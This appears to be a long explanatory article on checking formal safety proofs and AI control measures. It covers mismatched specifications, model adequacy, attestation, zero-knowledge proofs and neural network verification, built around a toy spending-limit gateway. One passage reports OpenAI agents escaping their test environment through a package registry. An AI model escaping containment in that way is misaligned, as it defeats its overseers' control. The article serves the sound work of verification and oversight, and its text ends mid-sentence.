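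The researchers demonstrate the danger with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof. The Lean proof therefore did not show that the written proof was correct.

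The public response has mostly accepted the finding. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) also concludes that the Lean lemma is strictly weaker, and Eigner and colleagues based an auditing procedure on the paper. Reed's (2026) report for the news site El-Balad includes no reply from OpenAI. Reed calls the mismatch a "Proof Error" in the headline, but Hansen told reporters, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong."

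OpenAI could reasonably reply that it described the repository as containing formalisations of the paper's "results", and that a lemma's exact constants are not among the main results. On that reading, the description is accurate. But a reader could also take it to mean that Lean had checked the paper's argument, which it had not done for these two steps.

A team validating the gateway would face the same issue if the developer supplied an explanation with the Lean proof. The explanation might say that the limit holds because the agent makes only small requests, while the proof correctly relies on the gateway's test. The team could approve the safety claim but shouldn't approve the explanation, because an engineer who believed it might later remove the test as unnecessary.

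### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about faithful translation, which they informally describe as "harder than any computational problem". The proof relies on mathematical texts that mention an object without establishing that it exists.

Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For a chosen polynomial p, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

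The algebra is trivial, but n may not exist. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n. There is then no smallest n without a solution, so r is undefined and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. A careless translator would use `sInf`, which sets the missing n to 0 and so makes r equal to 1. Lean would then accept the remark as a theorem.

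A perfect translator must therefore decide whether there is an n for which every choice of x₁, …, xₖ fails to solve the equation. This combines the "there is" of a Σ₁ statement with the "for all" of a Π₁ statement. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no program can answer correctly for every polynomial, even if it can consult an infallible source on the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops).

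They then add further alternations of "for all" and "there is" to the definition of n, and each one makes the question harder. Logicians arrange such questions on an infinite ladder of difficulty, and a translator that always gave a correct answer would have to solve problems on every finite rung. This is what "harder than any computational problem" means here, with "computational problem" covering only problems on some finite rung.

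This matters much less to a team judging one short statement, for three reasons.

- The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every text. No program solves the halting problem either, but people routinely prove that particular programs stop.
- The theorem applies to a translator that must always give an answer. A validation team can withhold approval and ask the developer to reword the claim.
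- The hard cases depend on whether an object exists. The gateway theorem mentions only finite lists of requests and their totals, which certainly exist. For a less simple claim, the team can require a proof that every object in it exists.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a different limit that is more relevant to the team, building on a 1988 argument by the philosopher James Fetzer. Software can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but it can't prove that a formal statement matches an English sentence. To compare them rigorously, somebody must first formalise the sentence, and then the same doubt applies to the new formal statement. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the process can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means what people intended.

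The argument shows that a proof can't settle whether the formal statement matches the developer's English claim. It's less clear that the final judgement must be human, since a language model can also compare the two and give an opinion. Nobody can prove that opinion correct, but people can measure how often models get it right.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the original claim. Their examples come from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, and from ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The table's last column applies each mismatch to the payment gateway.

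| Mismatch | Example from mathematics | Possible example for the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| "For every" and "there is" are in the wrong order | A bound behind Flyspeck used a constant that could vary with the packing, when one constant had to work for all packings | Every day has some limit that its payments don't exceed, when one limit should hold for every day |
| The developer proves a substitute statement | Flyspeck proved a statement about packings in finite containers, from which people recover the usual one | The theorem limits the running total, when the claim is about money leaving the account |
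| The statement uses home-made definitions | OpenAI's August statements contain 218 definitions of their own | The developer's definition of "payment" leaves out bank fees |
| The statement covers too few cases | One definition in OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture considers only some of the relevant spaces, which may be harmless | The theorem covers only requests in whole pounds |
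| It is in doubt whether the object satisfies a condition | Critics disputed whether the groups in the same counterexample satisfy one of its conditions | The limit holds for gateways that handle one request at a time, and this gateway may not |
| The encoding differs from the real thing | A result about the closest vector problem, which matters in cryptography, uses its own definition of a computer | The theorem counts pounds, but the program counts pence |

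Swapping the order of two phrases is enough to make the gateway example in the first row vacuous. The payments on any one day add up to some total, so every day has some limit that they don't exceed, however badly the gateway works.

The fifth category is a less convincing example than the others of a mismatch between the formal statement and the developer's claim. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's theorem explicitly includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, a proof the checker accepts already shows that the groups satisfy the condition, unless the checker is faulty or another definition is wrong. For the gateway, the question is whether the real program handles one request at a time, which concerns model adequacy.

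Kallel and El Louadi don't claim that the list is complete, and they have not yet tried it on a large collection of proofs. The vacuous theorem about the remaining budget doesn't fit the list well. They advise developers to use definitions from a shared library where possible, since many people have already examined them. But the error in `budget_left` comes from Lean's standard subtraction, so a team should read shared definitions too, at least those for arithmetic and default values.

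### Agreeing on the meaning first

The validation team's best protection is still to write its own formal statement before reading the developer's. Eigner and colleagues add that the team should freeze the wording of the claims before running any tool. Otherwise, someone who finds a claim hard to prove may quietly replace it with an easier one. Each person or tool should also work from the frozen English wording, because copying another tool's formal version would copy its mistakes.

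If a claim has two reasonable readings, Eigner and colleagues check both. One of their test claims was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Lean proved that the maximum is not exactly 0.37 but rounds to 0.37. The author then has to decide which reading was meant.

The word "day" in the gateway's claim is similarly ambiguous. It could mean a calendar day or any 24-hour period, and the limit holds only for the first. Checking both readings would give the owner a proof of the first and a counterexample to the second, showing that the developer had proved the less useful version.

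### Testing the statement

A team can test a specification much as programmers test code, by trying it on cases where the answer is known. It might first use Lean to check some simple consequences of the definitions. For example, requests for £60 and £40 should give a total of £100, and a further request for £1 should leave the total unchanged. The team should also try an empty list, 0, and the largest permitted value. Trying 0 would have shown that the Fermat theorem was misstated.

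The team can also break the system on purpose by changing one condition or number, then run the check again. Eigner and colleagues call this a perturbation test. If the proof still passes when the change ought to matter, the theorem doesn't depend on what the team changed. The table shows the results for the two versions of the gateway's specification.

| Gateway | 100 − t ≥ 0 in `Nat` | t ≤ 100 |
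|---|---|---|
| Follows the correct rule | True | True |
| Approves every request | True | False, for example after one request for £101 |
| Refuses every request | True | True |

The second row shows which specification is vacuous, since no useful spending limit could hold for a gateway that approves everything. The third row shows a limitation of the correct specification, which is satisfied even by a useless gateway that never pays a bill. If the owner also wants the bills paid, the team needs to prove that the gateway approves every request that would keep the total within £100.

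These tests require no special expertise in logic, and Lean can run them in seconds. They can show that a specification is wrong, but passing them doesn't prove that it is right. For example, the statement t ≤ 100 passes the test in the second row even if the owner wanted an overnight limit.

### Translating back into words

The team can also translate the formal statement literally into English and compare the result with the original claim. The translator should not see the original claim, or it may repeat what the developer intended and miss what the formal statement means. For `budget_left`, a careful translation would be "100 minus the total, or zero if the total is above 100, is at least zero." This wording makes it obvious that the theorem is true whatever the total is.

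*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) measured how much this helps. The paper's tool, Monty, turns sentences about the behaviour of Java programs into formal assertions in four steps.

1. A language model writes several candidate assertions for each sentence.
2. Monty checks that each candidate compiles, then runs the program on generated inputs to see whether the assertion holds.
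3. A model translates each candidate back into English and scores how well its clauses match those of the original sentence.
4. If two plausible candidates remain, Monty finds an input on which they differ and asks the user which result is right.

Monty doesn't assume that the program is correct, so it keeps both the most plausible candidate that the program satisfies and the most plausible one that the program violates. This matters for validation because a tool that always chose the reading under which the program passed would hide the program's faults.

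Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 sentences about 22 Java classes. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the share of returned assertions that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of sentences and from 64% to 85% on another. The improvement was smaller with larger models. These experiments simulated the user with a program that had access to the right answer, and real users would make some mistakes.

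Even in the better result, about one in twelve returned assertions is wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for finding bugs in ordinary software, but it is far too high for approving a safety claim without further checks. The sentences were also short and described familiar operations on lists and similar data.

One of the paper's examples shows why translating back to English isn't enough. The original sentence was that inserting an element at a valid position in a list puts that element there. One candidate formalization failed if the inserted element was `null`, Java's value for "nothing". Its English translation didn't mention this case, so the candidate received a perfect score. Monty found the difference by testing a concrete input and resolved it by asking about `null`.

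AI models can fail badly when they check translations of longer texts. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 accepted definitions and theorems. Other AI models did most of the work of checking whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book. Meta had reported that the system formalised 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. This is one user's assessment of one book, though others in the discussion also criticised the project.

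Eigner and colleagues admit that their procedure has a similar weakness. The same AI model writes the formal statements, translates them back and does the audit, so it can repeat a misreading at each step. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reviewer. They have not measured how many mistakes the procedure catches, and their published example covers only two claims and leaves out the audit.

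The formal statement of a safety claim like the gateway's is short enough for a person to check. Kallel and El Louadi propose having a named expert do this check and publishing the expert's name. For OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, the project's records describe the review only as "agent-reviewed". The validation team should name the person who approved the statement. That person should understand both Lean and the firm's payments, because a Lean expert might not know that the bank charges fees, and an accountant might not know that 100 − 250 equals 0 with natural numbers in Lean.

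## Does the proof describe the system that is deployed?

Suppose a Lean expert and the firm's accountant agree that `within_limit` states the limit the owner wants. The theorem is still about `step`, a two-line definition in a Lean file. The program that handles the firm's money is written in another language, runs on a server with an operating system, and connects to a bank over a network. Model adequacy is the degree to which the mathematical model used in a proof matches the deployed system. A proof checker can't measure it because the checker receives only the model.

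To support a claim that something never happens, a model has to include every behaviour of the real system that bears on the claim, but it can leave out the rest. It can also include extra behaviours. The gateway's model lets the agent request any amount in any order, although a real agent would mostly pay ordinary bills. The extra cases may make the theorem harder to prove, but they can't make it misleading. The theorem can mislead if the model omits a relevant behaviour. If D is the set of things the deployed gateway can do and M is the set of things the model allows, a proof about M covers the real gateway only when D is contained in M.

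### Guaranteed safe AI and four conditions

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals to control AI systems with proofs. In these proposals, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The gateway is a very small example, in which `step` and `total` are the world model, t ≤ 100 is the specification and Lean is the verifier.

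Most uses would need a much larger world model. An AI that balances an electricity grid has to cope with weather, changing demand and broken equipment, and nobody can guarantee that the power will never fail. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, therefore allows specifications that limit the probability of harm, for example relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. A validation team would then have to judge the model's probabilities as well as its list of possible events.

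Kang and Kim argue that an accepted safety proof guarantees the safety of a deployed system only if four conditions hold.

1. The verifier is sound, so it accepts only real proofs.
2. The theory in which the proof is written is consistent.
3. The mathematical definitions are adequate, so the formal word "safe" means what people mean by it.
4. The schema is adequate. The schema says which real thing each symbol in the model stands for, and it is adequate if the deployed system can do nothing that the model can't.

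The fourth condition is model adequacy. Kang and Kim present the conditions as necessary, but for a claim like the gateway's they are also sufficient together. If the verifier is sound, a real proof exists. If the theory is also consistent, the theorem is true, because if any list of requests broke the limit, Lean could calculate its total and disprove the theorem, contradicting the existing proof. If the definitions are adequate, the theorem states a fact about spending in the model, and if the schema is adequate, that fact also holds for the firm's bank account.

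Many proofs can share the first three conditions. A repair to Lean's kernel, for example, benefits everyone who uses Lean. But somebody has to judge the schema afresh for each deployed system, and attackers will look for mistakes in it. Mathematics is no guide here, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs no schema. As Kang and Kim remark, the zeta function is not deployed anywhere.

Kang and Kim's example of a bad schema is the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026. The agents could reach a package registry, a server from which programs download software libraries. OpenAI's tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but an agent could also make the real registry send requests to other machines. Nobody had written a safety proof for the environment. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption as the tests would have been valid,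 and the agents would still have escaped.

### Two requests at once

The gateway's model handles one request at a time, but real servers often run several request handlers, called threads, at once. Each handler reads the total, tests the request, pays, and stores the new total, and the server may switch between handlers after any of these steps. The table traces two £40 requests that arrive together when the total is 60.

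| Step | Handler A | Handler B | Stored total | Paid out that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 60 | | 60 | £60 |
| 2 | | Reads 60 | 60 | £60 |
| 3 | Finds 60 + 40 ≤ 100, pays £40, stores 100 | | 100 | £100 |
| 4 | | Finds 60 + 40 ≤ 100, pays £40, stores 100 | 100 | £140 |

The stored total ends at 100, so t ≤ 100 is true even on the faulty server, and a team that monitored only t would miss the fault. The proof of `within_limit` is still valid because its model contains no run like this one.

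If the developer wrote a more detailed model, with separate steps for reading and storing, the theorem would be false. The usual repair is a lock, which makes each handler finish all its steps before another can begin. With a lock, every run of the program corresponds to some ordered list of requests. The existing theorem covers every such list, so the developer doesn't need a new proof of the limit, but the validation team has to confirm that the lock works. If the firm later adds a second server, a lock on the first will not stop the second from reading an old total.

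### A payment route outside the model

Now suppose the lock works and the firm has one server, but the agent also has a login for an office supplier whose website has the firm's credit card on file. If the agent orders £500 of printer ink there, the gateway never receives a request, so the total doesn't change and the theorem is still true.

A gateway can block only the payments that reach it, so the developer's claim also assumes that the agent has no other way to spend the firm's money. A team can test this assumption by listing the routes for spending the money, with the bank's help, and closing or limiting each one. Kang and Kim note that when the routes are few enough to list, people can check them outright, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the real system. The list can go out of date when, for example, someone in the office saves a card on another website.

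A much larger loss of this kind occurred in April 2026, when a bridge used by the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million. A bridge moves assets between blockchains. According to Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, every audited component on the blockchain met its specification, and the compromise happened in the ordinary computer systems around them. Proving that the components met those specifications would not have prevented the loss.

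The firm could compare its bank and card statements with the gateway's records each day. This would expose both the double payment and the printer ink, though only after the money had gone. Ammann's plan includes monitoring of this kind, in which software checks whether real-world events match the mathematical model and reports anomalies.

### Comparing a model with the real program

A developer can sometimes prove that a program matches its model. Category Labs did this for a rule in the Monad blockchain that is meant to ensure users can pay their fees. Its engineers started from a design document before any code existed, and found a mistake in the design within a few weeks. Their first proof was only about a model. They later proved that the C++ function implementing the rule is equivalent to the model, which connected the first proof to the program.

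For most software, testing is a more realistic way to compare the formal model with the deployed program. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, in Lean. The agents ran each Lean version against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython.

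The copies reproduce awkward details, such as the way a computer's whole numbers start again from 0 when they get too large. The gateway's model leaves this out, since Lean's `Nat` has no upper limit. Suppose the real gateway stores amounts as 32-bit numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295. If t is 60 and the agent requests £4,294,967,276, the sum wraps round to 40, and the gateway approves the payment. The bank would presumably refuse it, but the owner bought the gateway so as not to rely on the bank.

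Tests of this kind can miss a mismatch, just as tests of any program can miss a bug. A proof about a model is therefore less conclusive than a bug found with one. Andrews and Zhang's work led to 418 bug reports, including about 55 bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. An engineer can reproduce such a bug in the real program, which confirms it even if the model was inaccurate. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same distinction. They consider AI-driven formalisation very effective at finding bugs, but don't think it yet shows whether the code is correct.

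Attacking the finished system is another good test of a model, because attackers don't have to stay within the model's assumptions. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the operating system kernel seL4, held up when testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

### The project on 123 libraries

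Most proofs about software concern the source code. A compiler translates that code into machine instructions, and a mistake in the compiler can introduce a bug that the proof doesn't cover. In the project on 123 open-source libraries, Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled instructions. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this approach also allows a single model of the processor to replace separate models of many programming languages.

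The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program machine-generated input to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on open-source software. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a formal property of the compiled program, that Claude wrote the proofs, and that Rocq's kernel checked them. A fuzz test tries as many inputs as time allows, while the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

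The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to both Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Keles mentions a billion lines but doesn't explain what he counted. OpenNET reports that a compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. The work took a few weeks.

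OpenNET also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, which could make a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. Claude had to repair some libraries before it could prove that they never crash, and in those cases the proof applies to the repaired code. A firm that runs an older release may still have a bug that Claude removed.

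The model also differs from many of the computers on which people use these libraries.

| What the proofs assume | What may differ in practice |
|---|---|
| The processor is a RISC-V chip | Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different instructions |
| The program has a single thread | Many programs run several threads at once |
| All the code is in one file | Many programs load library code when they start, and may load a different version |
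| The program has a fixed amount of memory | The real machine may provide less |
| Linux and the hardware behave as described | Either may have faults |
| Input is under 64 megabytes and arrives through one of 239 entry points | A program may accept larger files or call other functions |

Even within these limits, a payment gateway that approved every request would satisfy the specification as long as it exited normally. For this reason, Keles wants people to state which properties of which system have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

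Google DeepMind has since published proofs that match real use more closely. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the main security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Their proofs cover unmodified code, compiled for the AArch64 processors in most current phones. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that readers have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are about three times the size of Lean's kernel, so a small team could read them all, but reading alone wouldn't establish that they describe a real processor.

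### What an outside team would have to re-check

Anthropic invited others to verify the results on the 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes, the company is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it couldn't prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. The list doesn't include the proofs for libraries that Claude had to repair. Anthropic may be holding these back because they would point attackers to bugs that many users haven't fixed. Until it releases them, outsiders can't re-check that part of the result. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent re-run of the rest.

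A team that took up the invitation would have five jobs.

1. It would compile each library again and confirm that the result is identical to the program in the proof.
2. It would run Rocq on the proofs and list their axioms.
3. It would read the rules that turn a fuzz test into a formal property, to make sure that the property really excludes crashes.
4. It would compare the models of RISC-V and Linux with real machines.
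5. It would compare the proofs' assumptions with the way its own organisation uses the library.

The first two jobs mostly need computers, although the proofs are about ten times as long as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The third and fourth need experts, but the results would apply to all 239 entry points. Every user has to do the fifth separately.

Another part of the same research shows how a team could do the fourth. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the others were known edge cases. A proof about the description would not have applied to real Python on those programs, of which there were around 850.

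### Tying a proof to the running program

After the team approves a proof about one version of the gateway, the firm might install another. Anyone can detect the difference by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from their contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The team records the hash of the program that the proof describes, and the firm compares it with the hash of the program on its server.

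If the proof is about source code, the team also has to connect the source to the compiled program. In a reproducible build, the same source, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler inserts the time or the name of a folder. Once the developer has removed such differences, several people can compile the source and compare hashes, much as volunteers did with the export of the Riemann proof. The comparison will reveal if one machine has been tampered with, because its hash will differ from the others, but it won't reveal a mistake in the compiler, because everybody will reproduce it.

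A remote team has a further problem, because a compromised server could send back the hash the team expects. Hardware attestation addresses this with a special chip.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. When the server loads the gateway, the chip calculates the program's hash.
3. The team sends the server a new random number.
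4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
5. The team checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in its records.

The signed answer identifies the program that the server loaded. It doesn't cover a card saved on a supplier's website, and it covers the gateway's settings only if the chip hashes them too. The team also has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, written for parties with little reason to trust each other, doesn't rely on signing keys or tamper-evident seals as the only defence.

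Keeping the attested program small helps. In Anthropic's design for protecting confidential data, most of the software that runs an AI model for users is on an untrusted side, where engineers can change it often. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. If the loader works, the data remains confidential whatever the rest of the software does, so a validation team could focus on the loader. The signature is evidence that people reviewed a program, but a developer could also configure the build server to require an accepted proof.

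### When the weights or the code are secret

A team can use a hash to recognise a file it has never seen, but the hash doesn't show whether the file is safe. Developers often refuse to share a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a competitor or attacker could copy them. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to weights, including the ones below.

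*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a method in which the developer gives the verifier signed hashes of its records but keeps the records. The verifier later picks some of the records at random, and the developer must enter them into a secure environment that reveals only an agreed result. The developer can't rewrite a record after seeing which ones the verifier picked, because the record would no longer match its signed hash.

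Suppose a developer has falsified 1% of 10,000 records. If the verifier checks 300 of them at random, the probability of catching at least one false record is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If only one record is false, the probability is 3%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting repeated falsification but poor at finding a single false record, even if it hides a disastrous run.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The firm could use one to prove that its payments add up to no more than £100 without naming its suppliers. Many systems work roughly like this:

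1. The prover commits to the secret data, as with a hash.
2. Software turns the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct.
3. The prover encodes the intermediate results as polynomials, and random values hide the data.
4. The verifier checks the equations at random points.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at most at d points. If d is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10³² of passing a check at one random point.

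This kind of proof normally covers a single run of a program. zkSecurity, a company that audits such systems, explains that the proof can still be valid when the program has a bug, and that outsiders who see only the commitments may be unable to work out what went wrong. One of its researchers is therefore having AI agents write programs together with Lean proofs that the programs are correct.

The equations also need an adequacy check. If they leave out one of the processor's rules, a cheat can prove a run that could never have happened. SP1 makes zero-knowledge proofs about RISC-V programs, and the Ethereum Foundation describes Lean proofs that some of SP1's equations match the processor's instructions. Readers still have to trust the official RISC-V model and the tools that copied the equations into Lean. A project listed on Reservoir checks the copying by showing that the equations in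 its proofs are exactly those SP1's code produces.

A cryptographic certificate of validity lets a developer make a claim about every run of a secret program by combining an ordinary proof with a zero-knowledge proof. The developer runs a proof checker on the secret program and its secret proof, then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the checker accepted them. The public certificate contains the specification and the program's hash. Anyone can confirm that a program with that hash meets the specification, without seeing the program. The specification must be public and must refer to things that outsiders understand, such as payments from a bank account, or they won't know what the developer has proved.

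Secrecy makes soundness bugs harder to deal with. After the Lean developers fixed the Collatz bug, anyone who had a proof could recheck it. Someone who has only a certificate has no proof to recheck and would have to ask the developer for a new certificate.

In an attestable audit, the auditor's tests and the developer's model run together in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operator can't read. Both sides first use attestation to confirm that the enclave contains the audit program they agreed on. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The enclave releases only the result, signed together with the hashes of the weights and the tests. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the test questions. Users can later ask for attestation that the service they are using runs weights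 with the same hash.

| Method | Main cost | What the team still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and random checks | Storing all the records and re-running a sample, 3% of them in the example | The secure environment, and the completeness of the records |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a run | Far more computing than the run itself, for every run | The cryptography, the equations and the program |
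| Certificate of validity | Far more computing than an ordinary proof check, but only once for each version | The cryptography, the equations, the proof checker, the specification and the model |
| Attestable audit | Much closer to the cost of an ordinary test, plus suitable hardware | The chip, its manufacturer, the audit program and the choice of tests |

An enclave could also run Lean on a secret proof. This would serve much the same purpose as a certificate of validity with far less computing, but somebody who broke into the chip could forge the result. For large AI models, computing requirements probably favor enclaves for now, because a single answer can involve billions of multiplications and the equations in a zero-knowledge proof have to account for all of them. In its plan, MIRI prefers to evaluate evidence on isolated machines and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative "if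 and when they mature".

### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running its Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only when there is evidence that its actions are safe.

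Ammann, who directs the programme, published a new plan in 2026 that gives two reasons for changing course. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled its own work on training models and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. These tools include ways for people to audit what AI systems write, and a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

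The decision about training looks sound, because within months of the new plan, AI systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written millions of lines of proof about widely used software. The other change gives up more, because a consensus on gatekeepers might have put pressure on developers who don't want proofs, while better tools make proofs easier to produce for those who do.

The 2026 plan lists moving proofs between organisations as an open problem. Ammann argues that a proof's value is limited by how many parties are prepared to act on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that it is about the system the company actually uses, but the company may not want to reveal details of that system. Ammann names zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and supply-chain security as relevant, but thinks that adapting them to systems of this size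 and kind needs more research. Hashes and attestation can establish which program is running, but not whether the proof's model describes the program's surroundings.

The same problem arises when one team builds on another's verified component. Suppose the gateway's developer uses one of the 123 libraries to read invoices. The library's proof assumes a single thread, but the gateway runs several. Both proofs can be correct, yet the library's proof doesn't apply to the combined program. To rely on that proof, the developer would have to run the library as a separate single-threaded program, reject invoices of 64 megabytes or more, and use only the entry points the proof covers. The developer would also have to install a RISC-V processor or find another reason to believe that the library won't crash on the firm's current processor.

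## Safety claims about a neural network itself

The proof about the payment gateway doesn't depend on the agent's neural network, because the limit holds whatever the agent requests. That approach fails when safety depends on the network's output. ACAS Xu, for example, is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. An outer program can't easily check whether a turn is good, so researchers try to prove properties of the networks themselves.

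A neural network verifier proves bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers that describe the situation and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One claim is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 186 claims about these networks. The best verifiers proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

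Larger networks are much harder to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never accept a false claim but sometimes answer "unknown" for a true one. An "unknown" result, like a rejected Lean proof, is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

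### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, and the developer claims that y is never negative.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, works out a range for each part separately.

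1. x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU is also between 0 and 2.
2. x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU is between 0 and 1.
3. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0, so −1 ≤ y ≤ 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. To get y = −1, the first ReLU would have to be 0 while the second is 1. That can't happen, because the first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic can't rule this out because it bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same inputs.

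A verifier can do better by splitting the region into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases, y cannot be negative.

The split and the two linear arguments form a certificate. In each case, the checker multiplies the input limits x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 by the numbers in the table and adds the results.

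| Case | Formula for y | Multiplier for x₁ ≥ 0 | Multiplier for x₂ ≥ 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2x₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0 |
| x₁ < x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0 |

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole region and that the formulas and sums are right. Its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so every case that a verifier can rule out has a certificate like this.

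Verification is difficult because the number of cases can grow exponentially. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need a split, and n splits can produce 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using bounds to show that a ReLU's input never changes sign within the region. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU needs no split.

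### Writing the claim so that another tool can read it

A validation team can re-run the developer's claim with a different verifier only if both tools read the same files. ONNX is a common file format for neural networks, and VNN-LIB is a language for claims about them. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the example looks like this after an opening line that states the version:

```
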